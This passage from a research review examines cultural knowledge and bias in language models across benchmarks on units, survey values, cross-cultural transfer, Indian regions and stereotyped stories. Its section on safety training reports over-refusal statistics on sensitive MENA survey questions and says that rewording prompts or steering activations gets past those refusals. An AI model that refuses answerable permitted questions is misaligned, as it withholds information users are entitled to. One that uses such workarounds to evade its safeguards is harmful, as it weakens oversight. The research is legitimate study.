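However, a larger share doesn't mean more American errors. If a model gets 30% of answers wrong and a fifth of those errors are American, 6% of its answers are American errors. For a better model that gets 10% wrong, with two fifths of the errors American, the figure is only 4%. The judge also counted a wrong answer as American even if it mentioned the American answer only for comparison. A model that lacks a Mexican fact might well fall back on the American one, so this result fits either explanation.

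### Recognising a user's country without acting on it

LocQA gives a model no clue except the language. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) supplied better clues and checked whether models had understood them. Their dataset, CAPRI, has nearly 5,000 English conversations between a user and a chatbot, most of which end with a question about a measurement in a picture, such as the temperature on a thermometer. Hints in each conversation point to one of ten countries. A French user might mention shopping at Fnac or give a phone number in the French format.

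In one test, the model names the user's country. In the other, it answers the question about the picture and is scored only on the unit, which should be °C for the French user and °F for an American.

After one hint, models identified the country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. It started at 30% to 60% correct because a model can guess a likely unit from the picture. When the user said "I am from France", the gap narrowed for every model family except Llama.

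The models probably don't fail for lack of knowledge, because facts such as France's use of Celsius are widely documented. The effect of reasoning supports this. When the prompt told the best models to work out the user's background before answering, they chose units about as accurately as they identified countries. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped less, and smaller Qwen and Gemma models fell short even with the instruction.

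The models' assumptions were also inconsistent when they had no hints. When they named a country, it was most often the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units. Their prices were more in line with a US setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

Human annotators who played the chatbot also made mistakes. They chose the right unit 91% of the time for users from the country they knew and 75% of the time for American users included as a check. Units are an unusually easy case because each country has a standard and most of the ten countries have plenty of text online. The results therefore provide little evidence about customs that few people have written about.

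### Answers that safety training holds back

A model may also have local knowledge but refuse to give it. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models with 1.53 million survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They identified 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

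A refusal contains no answer to score, so they looked at the probabilities behind it. When a model begins to write a refusal, each option on the survey scale still has some probability of coming next. The researchers kept only the options, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer *ŷ*. They then compared it with the country's survey mean *y*:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

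Suppose options 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 1.7, and if the survey mean is 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, while the models' stated answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models that were trained further after pretraining. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, by which they mean that training blocks an answer the model has already formed.

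Results from successive training stages support the idea. OLMo 32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after instruction tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Its open answers scored 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at the same stages, so the later training added refusals without making those answers less accurate.

To tell suppressed knowledge from wrong knowledge, the researchers sorted the 29 questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the open answers were:

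- **Suppressed:** models often refused 11 of the questions but were accurate when they did answer. A different prompt may get past the refusal, and so may changes to the preference data that taught the model to refuse.
- **Wrong:** models readily answered nine questions, mostly on gender equality, but their answers didn't match the surveys. There is no refusal to get past, so the researchers expect only training data from the region to help.
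- **Neither:** models answered the other nine readily and accurately.

The effect of changing the prompt fits this division. Asking how an average Jordanian would respond, instead of telling the model to imagine being Jordanian, cut refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6% and brought answers closer to the survey means. The change barely helped base models, which have no safety training to bypass. But it also made answers reflect less of the disagreement within each country.

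The researchers could also switch refusals on and off by changing a model's activations, and the answers it gave with refusals off matched the hidden probabilities. This is good evidence that some models withhold answers they could give, but the evidence that those answers reflect local knowledge is weaker. The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the two figures come largely from different questions. Models refused questions about homosexuality most often, and these may be easier to get right if opinion in the region is one-sided. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average difference disappeared.

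The hidden answers also contained little information about particular countries. In most models, they matched the majority view in the country named in the prompt only slightly better than the majority views elsewhere. They may therefore have reflected a general picture of the region rather than knowledge of Algeria or Iraq. Models distinguished even less between the countries when prompted in Arabic, giving the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English.

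### Well-represented cultures

For well-represented cultures, most of the evidence suggests that models have local knowledge but fail to use it. The unit experiments show this most clearly, and the explicit–implicit localisation gap and the partial recovery through steering also support it. *TALES* (2025) found a similar pattern in longer writing, where models misrepresented Indian culture in stories but correctly answered 77% of questions testing the same knowledge in English.

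Models can still get local facts wrong when a question names the country. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested GPT-4.1 on short questions that named a place and asked about everyday life there. In English, it scored 72.0% for Australia and 67.4% for France, but only 59.0% for Sweden and 54.0% for Japan. Strict scoring may account for some of the errors, because an answer had to match one that local people had given. The remaining errors concern facts that GPT-4.1 either doesn't have or can't retrieve.

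Better prompts may not be enough to correct models' answers about values. On gender equality in the Middle East and North Africa, models gave wrong answers even when the prompt named the country and they didn't refuse to answer.

### Low-resource cultures

Sahu and colleagues' general hypothesis that models lack local knowledge has stronger support for cultures with less text. On the same test of everyday life, GPT-4.1 scored 47.4% for Sri Lanka and 43.4% for Morocco. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) connects such gaps to training data. The model it studied had memorised at least one food for 97 of 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more of its foods the model had memorised (rank correlation 0.67).

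In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers to write 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. They asked each question both as multiple choice and as an open question. A native speaker rated the open answers to 59 of the questions. On those 59, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2% and 26.0%.

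For six of the eight models, cultural knowledge scores did not differ significantly between English and Igbo. Uzor and colleagues conclude that models have not learned Igbo culture in any language and that the multiple-choice scores reflect pattern matching. This is probably right for most of the models, but not for Gemini, whose knowledge score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo. Gemini therefore had some knowledge that it did not use when questioned in English.

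The multiple-choice results could also mean that models recognise facts they can't produce. That depends largely on how plausible the wrong options are. One of them explains a proverb about sharing within the family as a call for equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A person who knows nothing about the Igbo could probably rule that out. Giving the same questions to such people would show how much of the 87% requires any knowledge of the culture. A second rater would also help, because one person scored all the open answers.

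*The Masked Advantage* offers some evidence of unused knowledge in languages with less text. It estimates each model's ability θ on cultural and general questions, in English and in the local language, and calculates

$$\text{knowledge gap} = \left(\theta_{\text{cultural, local}} - \theta_{\text{cultural, English}}\right) - \left(\theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}}\right)$$

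In Telugu and Nepali, models did a little worse on cultural questions than in English (an average difference of −0.27), but much less so than their general weakness in these languages (−1.22) would predict. The gap between the two differences, 0.95, was at least as large as the average for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French (0.77).

A positive gap shows that a model can access its knowledge better in the local language, but it doesn't show how much knowledge the model has. The calculation also depends on questions being equally hard after translation into English, which is doubtful for questions full of local terms. And it excludes any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, though these are the models most likely to lack the knowledge.

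Models can store facts that few people look up, yet fail to recall them. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it continue. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. For the least-visited fifth of pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. When reasoning models could think before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but failed to recall directly.

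These results may not extend to low-resource cultures. Developers are likely to train on even obscure Wikipedia pages, whereas Igbo communities pass on much of their knowledge orally. *DiSCo* (2026) finds that naming the location changes models' answers least for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam. Missing knowledge could explain this, but so could a default too strong for a prompt to overcome.

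### How an experiment could tell the explanations apart

None of these studies runs a full set of tests on the same facts for both kinds of culture. An experiment that did so would need facts written by local people from at least one well-represented culture and one low-resource culture. It would also help to use a model with public training data, so that researchers could check how often each fact appears there. They could then compare the model's answers under different conditions:

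| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no country named, right with the country named | The model doesn't apply the fact | Prompts, steering or context-dependent training |
| Wrong with the country named, right after reasoning or a partial hint | The model has stored the fact but struggles to recall it | More reasoning, or training that improves recall |
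| Right in only one language | The other language limits understanding or access | Asking in the better language, or improving the weaker one |
| A refusal, with hidden probabilities that match local answers | Safety training suppresses the answer | Different wording or different preference data |
| Wrong under every condition | The fact is probably missing | New training data or retrieval |

The tests would need controls, including general questions in the same languages to show how much of the difficulty is linguistic. The wrong options in multiple-choice questions would also have to be plausible to outsiders. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) suggests a useful method for testing hints, which is to give the model only the first token of the correct answer and compare the result with what happens when it is given an equally likely first token of a wrong answer of the same type. The model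 must still produce the rest of the answer.

A model that fails all these tests may still know the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts. Researchers would therefore also have to try the remedies. They could randomly split the facts that seem to be missing into two halves, add text about one half to the training data, and use prompts and steering on the other. If the prompts or steering recovered many of those facts, the model must already have known them.

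## Does a fix for one culture help others?

Researchers usually test a remedy on a few cultures and hope that it will work for many more. The claim that a remedy "generalises" can mean four different things:

- **Reusing a method:** developers apply the same method to each culture, with a new prompt or new data every time.
- **Transfer:** a model trains on one culture and improves on another.
- **Sharing a model:** one model, or one adapter, serves many cultures at once.
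- **Reaching regions:** a fix for a whole country also improves answers about the regions within it.

A method can work for several cultures even if training on one culture's data doesn't help the others, so each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if naming the country works for both Korea and Ethiopia, developers can reuse that method, but training a model on Korean data might still not help Ethiopians.

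### One prompt for twelve cultures

Most remedies have worked for more than one culture when developers redid them for each one, but some cultures gained more than others. Cultural prompts moved seven of the eight models Luther and Brown tested closer to the cultures named in the prompts, though the models had trouble matching Japan and China. Native speakers' ratings helped more in Chinese than in Japanese, and steering helped more for Russia than for France.

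Few of these tests included low-resource cultures. *DiSCo*, a benchmark from September 2026, covers twelve cultures, three of them low-resource: Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam. The other nine are Algeria, China, Greece, Indonesia, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Java.

The researchers took questions about everyday life from BLEnD, used a language model to remove the country names, and kept 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each has four options from four different cultures. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (US), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (UK). None of these is wrong when the question names no country, so the benchmark records whose option a model picks. It does this at four levels of context:

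| Level | What the prompt adds to the question and options |
|---|---|
| No context | Nothing |
| Location | The user's location, such as West Java |
| Location and request | The location, and a request for a familiar, locally appropriate choice |
| Facts | One fact about each option, such as that toast is a staple breakfast in the UK, but no location |

Six models answered every question with the options in four different orders. Some cultures appear as options more often than others, so the researchers adjusted for this when they calculated each culture's share of the choices:

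$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{s_c / n_c}{\sum_{k} s_k / n_k}$$

Here *s*_c is the number of times a model picked culture *c*'s option, and *n*_c is the number of times that option was available. The 12 shares add up to 1, so a model with no preference would give each culture about 0.083.

With no context, the UK had an average share of 0.182 and the US 0.170, about 35% combined. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria had 0.030 each. All six models showed this pattern.

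The next table shows how often each model picked the option from the user's location, which the researchers call compliance. Guessing would give 25%. The last two columns give the reported gap between four high-resource cultures (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) and the three low-resource ones.

| Model | Compliance, location | Compliance, location and request | Reported gap, no context | Reported gap, location and request |
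|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 66.1% | 0.122 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 66.1% | 0.122 | 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 63.7% | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6% | 58.0% | 0.111 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.7% | 55.9% | 0.104 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.5% | 49.6% | 0.097 | 0.151 |

A lopsided default did not make a model harder to steer. DeepSeek and Llama had the most lopsided defaults and followed the prompts best, while GPT-5.4 Nano had a more even default and followed them worst.

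The reported gap grew in every model. The researchers conclude that location prompts make chatbots more biased towards high-resource cultures in relative terms, and that developers need to change the training or add retrieval instead.

### Did the gap really widen?

Even if the gap had widened, the prompts would not have harmed low-resource cultures, because naming the location in the prompt raised the selection of local options for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam. The increase was 0.25 to 0.41 on the researchers' measure, depending on the model.

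The gap also seems to have narrowed because the two columns use different scales. The first compares shares, which add up to 1 across 12 cultures, while the second fits only compliance rates, each of which can reach 1 regardless of the others.

The second column can't contain differences in shares, as a rough calculation shows. With the location and the request, models complied about 48% of the time for the three low-resource cultures. Each culture on offer was the target in a quarter of the runs, so models picked these cultures' options at least 12% of the time, a share of about 0.04 each. The average gap in the second column is 0.168. If that were a gap in shares, the four high-resource cultures would have about 0.21 each, or 0.83 together. Adding 0.12 for the low-resource cultures and at least 0.22 for the other five gives nearly 1.2, but shares can't add up to more than 1.

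The table compares how often models picked a culture's option by default with how often they picked it for a user from that culture. Multiplying the shares by three puts both columns on the same scale, because models pick one option in four, so the selection rates of the 12 cultures add up to about 12 × 0.25 = 3.

| Cultures | No context | Location and request | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four high-resource cultures | 41% | 65% | 24 points |
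| Three low-resource cultures | 11% | 48% | 37 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 17 points | |

On this scale, the gap shrank by almost half, and the low-resource cultures gained more. The gap narrowed in all six models, and in Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, it fell from about 0.33 to 0.18.

The reported gains from naming the location have the same problem, since they subtract a share from a compliance rate. After conversion, naming only the location raised the rate by roughly 19 to 31 points for Northern Nigeria and 8 to 21 points for the UK. The UK rate had less room to rise because models already picked the British option more than half the time.

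Inequality remains even with the location and the request. Models picked the local option only 41% of the time for users in Northern Nigeria, 49% in Ethiopia and 55% in Assam. The researchers call every miss "stickiness" of the default, but a model could also miss because it knows little about a place such as Ethiopia, or because another option fits too. For example, people in Britain also eat eggs and porridge for breakfast, but only toast counts as the British answer.

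At the fourth level, the facts about the options barely changed the distribution of choices. The change, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap), never exceeded 0.018. The researchers conclude that the default is too entrenched for facts in a prompt to change.

However, these facts were no reason for the models' answers to change. The fact that porridge is common in West Java doesn't help answer a question about what "people" eat if the question doesn't specify which people. A better test would combine the facts with a location.

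The facts also had more effect than the divergence suggests, because many individual choices changed even though the overall distribution stayed nearly the same. Ethiopia's share rose from 0.030 to 0.045, and models tended to pick the option whose fact came first. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the same culture in all four orderings of the facts for only 36% of the questions.

### Western judgments and Japanese morality

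Transfer is a stronger claim than reuse because the model gets no training data from the second culture. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) reports an early test of transfer with three small Japanese models, which had to decide whether short statements described something morally wrong.

One dataset contained judgments by people in Japan, and the other, ETHICS, contained judgments by people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other's language, which helped separate the effects of culture and language. Jinnai then trained each model with DPO on each of the four versions. The table shows accuracy on new Japanese judgments.

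| Training data | CALM2 7B | llm-jp 13B | Swallow 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese judgments, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgments, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Western judgments, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western judgments, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

For all three models, Japanese judgments in English worked better than Western judgments in Japanese, though the difference for Swallow was under one point. The culture the judgments came from seems to have mattered more than the language they were written in. Western judgments still helped two of the models a good deal but made CALM2 worse.

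Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to do the task, since llm-jp started below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The two datasets also came from different recruitment platforms, so nationality was not the only difference between them.

In a second experiment, Jinnai trained CALM2 on ordinary chatbot requests translated from English. A reward model trained on very little Japanese ranked the answers. CALM2's accuracy on the Japanese judgments rose from 55.6% to 72.1%. This was nearly three quarters of the gain from training directly on Japanese judgments.

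The remaining difference could matter to users. Given the statement "I'm addicted to gambling", the model trained on Japanese judgments answered that gambling is morally wrong, matching the Japanese label. The model trained on translated requests answered that it could not tell.

### Twelve examples from one Arab country

Transfer should be easier between countries that share a language and much of their history. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the Arab world, where Egypt has far more online text than the United Arab Emirates. The test drew on 13 countries and used about 3,200 statements, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones.

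For each country, they chose 12 examples, one for each topic, such as food, weddings and family relationships. They then tried two methods, which had beaten ordinary fine-tuning and DPO in pilot tests:

- **In-context learning** puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone.
- **DITTO** is a variant of DPO that needs few examples. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the human-chosen examples more likely than those answers. The process then repeats with new answers from the partly trained model.

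The tests covered two multilingual models, Qwen and Gemma, and two built for Arabic, ALLaM and SILMA. In the multiple-choice task, a model picks an option. In the completion task, it must give the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong ones. The table shows average gains in percentage points across the 13 countries that supplied examples.

| Model | Multiple choice, before | Examples in prompt | DITTO | Completion, before | Examples in prompt | DITTO |
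|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.7% | +17.7 | +17.6 | 32.9% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6% | +3.6 | +22.8 | 32.5% | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9% | −14.9 | +0.1 | 36.4% | +3.5 | −1.3 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8% | +0.5 | +1.1 | 32.4% | +1.2 | +0.5 |

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge transfers across the region and that the models develop a broader understanding of Arab culture. The large multiple-choice gains are weak evidence for this, because a model that starts near chance can gain a lot just by learning how to answer this type of question. Gemma started barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. The two Arabic models, which already scored around 70%, gained almost nothing or got worse.

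Their test with examples from outside the Arab world supports the same conclusion. Qwen averaged 69.3% on the Arab multiple-choice questions with Arab examples in the prompt. It scored 68.7% with 12 American examples, 69.1% with examples from the Indonesian region of Aceh, and 71.1% with examples from Papua, also in Indonesia.

The researchers interpret this as transfer from a more distant culture. But a model can't learn what Emiratis serve at a wedding from American customs, so it more likely learned the format from the examples. Twelve examples with no cultural content would be a useful control.

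The completion task depends less on choosing an answer letter, so its small gains may be more informative. Arab examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.1 for American examples and 1.3 to 1.6 for Indonesian ones. Shared Arab culture may therefore account for about one point. With DITTO, however, American examples did better than the Arab average for both Qwen and ALLaM.

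Almheiri and colleagues also examined Qwen's activations after training it on Emirati examples. The activations distinguished Emirati culture more clearly than before, but there was little change for the other countries they studied. Accuracy still rose for all the countries, which again suggests that the model had learned something about the task.

### Distance, similarity and harm

Almheiri and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how much examples from one country helped another and the distance between their capital cities, although examples from similar countries should help most if transfer works through shared culture. For Gemma, the correlations ranged from −0.8 to 0.65, depending on which country supplied the examples.

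They also measured cultural similarity by turning each country's statements into vectors and comparing them. Average correlations between similarity and improvement ranged from −0.27 to 0.33, and were positive for the multilingual models on multiple choice and negative for the Arabic ones. Each correlation is based on about a dozen countries, so values this small could easily be due to chance.

Examples from the best-documented country also didn't produce the largest gains. Averaged over all models and methods, examples from Syria raised accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 2.5 for Egypt and 1.6 for Yemen. In a test that used 12 examples about food instead, Egypt's average gain was 6.2 points, close to the highest. That test covered only two models, but it suggests that the choice of examples may matter as much as the country.

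Training a model on data from one country can also make its answers about another worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned the Polish model Bielik on the survey answers of five groups of Americans. The distance between the model's answers and people's fell by an average of 10.4% for Slovak groups but rose by 50.2% for Chinese ones.

The test question, about the importance of God, explains much of this. On its ten-point scale, the average answer was 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. Training raised Bielik's answers for almost everyone. This helped with Slovakia because Slovaks answer this question much as Americans do, so the improvement doesn't show that Bielik learned anything about Slovakia. On a question where Slovaks and Americans disagree, the same training could make Bielik's answers for Slovakia worse.

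Across all 58 groups outside the training set, the average change was not statistically significant because gains and losses partly cancelled out. The average therefore did not show that answers for Chinese people got worse.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also tuned Qwen3-4B on groups of Chinese people. The tuned model moved further from four of the five target groups and from most other Chinese groups, but closer to Americans. Researchers need to check that a fix works for its target culture before asking whether it helps others.

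### One model for many cultures

A company with users in 50 countries would probably rather maintain one model than 50. The risk is that training the model on one culture's answers makes it less accurate for another. Suppose the answer to a question is 2 in half the training examples and 9 in the other half. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the answer with the smallest average squared error is 5.5, which matches neither group.

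*CuMA* (2026) calls this "mean collapse" and tries to prevent it by giving a model several LoRA adapters. A router decides how much to use each one, depending on the user's demographic profile *d*:

$$h' = W_0 h + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(d)\, B_i A_i h$$

Here *h* is the input to a layer, *W*₀ contains the original weights, and *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ is the product of the two thin matrices in adapter *i*. The router sets the weight *g*ᵢ to zero for most adapters, so people with conflicting values can get different combinations of them.

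However, sharing does not always cause interference. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), one adapter for three languages averaged 79.6% accuracy on questions about values, compared with 77.0% for separate adapters. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.5% in Indonesian and from 83.4% to 89.0% in Sinhala, but barely changed in Chinese. The adapters trained only on the final answer labels, so some of the improvement could come from more practice with the format.

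Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, made a similar comparison for five cultures. They trained models on World Values Survey answers, with and without generated variations, then tested them on tasks such as detecting hate speech, gender bias and spam. The scores are F1, which combines the share of relevant texts a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

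| Test language | Survey data, one culture → all five | Expanded data, one culture → all five |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.0 → 37.6 | 49.7 → 56.6 |
| Bengali | 49.2 → 48.3 | 46.3 → 49.3 |
| Chinese | 23.0 → 23.6 | 31.8 → 36.4 |
| Spanish | 49.8 → 45.4 | 53.4 → 50.6 |
| Turkish | 52.6 → 44.5 | 58.5 → 57.9 |

Pooling the cultures lowered four of the five scores with the plain survey data but raised three of the five with the expanded data. Zhang and colleagues see the losses as evidence of interference. The results are too noisy to conclude much more, since the standard deviation between runs was above 10 points on some tasks. Spam detection is also a doubtful test of cultural understanding.

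Their own system, CultureManager, trains a separate adapter for each culture. The model classifies each text by culture, and the system loads the matching adapter, or none if no culture fits. CultureManager had the highest average in four of the five languages. But its training examples came from web searches designed for each task, so separate adapters may not be the reason it beat the pooled models. Choosing an adapter is also easier when the texts are in five different languages than when, for example, someone in Ankara writes in English.

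The type of data may matter as much as the number of adapters. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives* that training on survey answers alone can blur the differences between cultures and interfere with factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia descriptions and stories about etiquette to the survey data made the cultures more distinct.

A shared model can also keep most of the benefit but still lean towards Western items in neutral contexts, as Lee and colleagues' single adapter for ten language settings did.

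### Regions within India

Nearly all these studies treat a country as one culture. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested that assumption in India. They asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions about everyday life, and counted an answer as the region's if at least four of the five gave it. For 515 of the questions, at least one region had such an answer.

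For 132 questions, people within each of the five regions of India agreed on an answer, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 of these (39.4%). For example, the most common gift for new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery with sweets in Central India. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, while those in Central India named kite flying.

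The exact percentage depends on strict matching, which counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. Five people recruited online also can't represent a region with tens or hundreds of millions of inhabitants, and people who don't speak English were probably underrepresented. Still, a difference like bull-taming versus kite flying doesn't depend on the scoring.

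To find out which region models treat as typical, the researchers used 79 questions with at least three different regional answers, without telling the models which region each answer came from. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered each question 30 times. If the models had no preference, they would choose each region about 20% of the time.

| Region | Share of choices, range across eight models |
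|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
| West | 12.9–17.7% |

Every model favoured Central and North India. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest three causes, which they did not test: most Indian-language text on the web is in Hindi, tokenizers split text in less common languages into more pieces, and Bollywood shapes the country's image. An even split between regions also ignores population, so a model guessing the most common practice in India would not necessarily choose each region equally often.

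The models do not seem to know much more about the regions they favour. When the question named the region, their overall accuracy was between 49% and 54% for every region, counting partly correct answers as half. Only 13% to 21% of answers were fully correct, but this understates what the models know. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude, 89 contained too much information and only one was just missing detail. The regional preference therefore looks more like a default than a lack of knowledge about the other regions.

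Any remedy that works at the level of a country can miss cultural differences within it. A prompt such as "answer for India" could replace an American default with a North Indian one, which might be little improvement for someone in Kolkata. Training on the most common national answer could do the same. A benchmark with one correct answer per country would count both results as successes.

Naming the region is an alternative, and *DiSCo* provides some support for it. When its prompts named Assam, models picked the Assamese option about 55% of the time, up from roughly 14% with no context. But *DiSCo* didn't compare this with a prompt that named only India. Running Madhusudan and colleagues' 79 questions before and after a national fix would show whether the fix helps all five regions or mainly the two that models already favour.

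### How far each kind of fix carries

The evidence best supports reusing a method across cultures. Developers can reasonably try the same prompt or training method on a new culture, but they should expect weaker results when the model contains less information about that culture, and should test each culture separately.

Training a model on examples from one culture has not been proven to teach it local knowledge about another. Such examples can teach the model how to do a task, and they can help where the two cultures agree. A country with little data of its own should not have to rely on its neighbour's.

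One model can serve many cultures, and sharing it may even help languages with little training data. Sharing makes most sense when the prompt indicates which culture applies. When cultures disagree and the prompt gives no such clue, separate adapters won't solve the problem either, because the system has no basis for choosing which one to load.

A fix for a national culture should not count as a fix for its regional cultures until somebody has tested it on them. In a country as varied as India, the safer assumption is that the fix will favour the regions the model already treats as typical when it answers questions about food, festivals and family customs.

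## Does adapting to a culture produce stereotypes and uniform answers?

A model can seem more local without representing a culture any better, for example by mentioning a country's best-known symbols in every answer or attributing the majority's opinion to everyone there. Khanuja and colleagues warn that prompts with a country name typically favour majority or prototypical answers. In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, such prompts made open-ended writing more uniform and more stereotyped.

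### Stories with the details swapped

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They wanted to know whether the models wrote different stories or changed only the details, for example by having Mark buy a sandwich after baseball practice and Biren buy a samosa after cricket practice.

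Researchers trained a classifier to identify which nationality a story was written for, then removed the words most associated with each nationality until the classifier did no better than chance. They had to remove between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. Many stories also shared stock phrases. In stories for 163 nationalities, the child's school had a name associated with the country, such as Maplewood in Canada, Sakura in Japan and Hanbok (a traditional dress) in South Korea.

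Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural details into a shared template. Removing distinctive words provides only weak evidence for this, because a story with a local plot would lose such words too. The stories also shared little exact wording. After the removal, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities had only about 2% of their four-word sequences in common. But they were 83% as similar as two stories for the same nationality, which suggests that nationality had little effect on the remaining text.

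For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes among these distinctive words were offensive on average. Each average may depend on very few words, because less than 2% of each country's distinctive words in GPT-4o mini's stories matched a list of known stereotypes.

*DIWALI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that adapted texts for Indian readers. The models often replaced individual items without connecting them to fitting events and situations. A benchmark that counts local names and dishes would give such texts a high score.

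### Why the majority answer scores well

Suppose 60% of people in a country answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and a model can't tell who holds which view. If it answers yes for everyone, it matches 60% of them. If it answers yes for a random 60% and no for the rest, it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A test that counts individual matches therefore favours the uniform answer, even though the mixed answers represent the country better.

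Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested whether fine-tuning pushes models towards uniform answers. They used 31 World Values Survey questions and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. The prompt described each respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

On an ordered scale, the similarity *S* of two answers is 1 minus the distance between them as a fraction of the largest possible distance. For example, answers of 2 and 3 on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. Where the options have no order, *S* is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Alignment is the average *S* between the model's answers and people's. Diversity is the average of 1 − *S* over pairs of the model's answers for personas from different countries. Both scores are scaled to run from 0 to 100.

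The researchers fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on survey answers from 20 people per country. One version of the training covered all 14 countries, and another left out the United States and Australia to test the influence of mainstream Western cultures. Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The table shows the other effects of training on all 14 countries.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Answers matching the most common human choice | Different options used per question |
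|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

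After training, most models gave nearly everyone the same answer to a given question. Leaving out the United States and Australia didn't help, and diversity still ended between 0.5 and 10.6.

The diversity score combines differences between countries with differences between individuals. If half the people in every country said yes and half said no, the score would be 50 even though the countries were identical. But a score near 5 means little of either difference remains.

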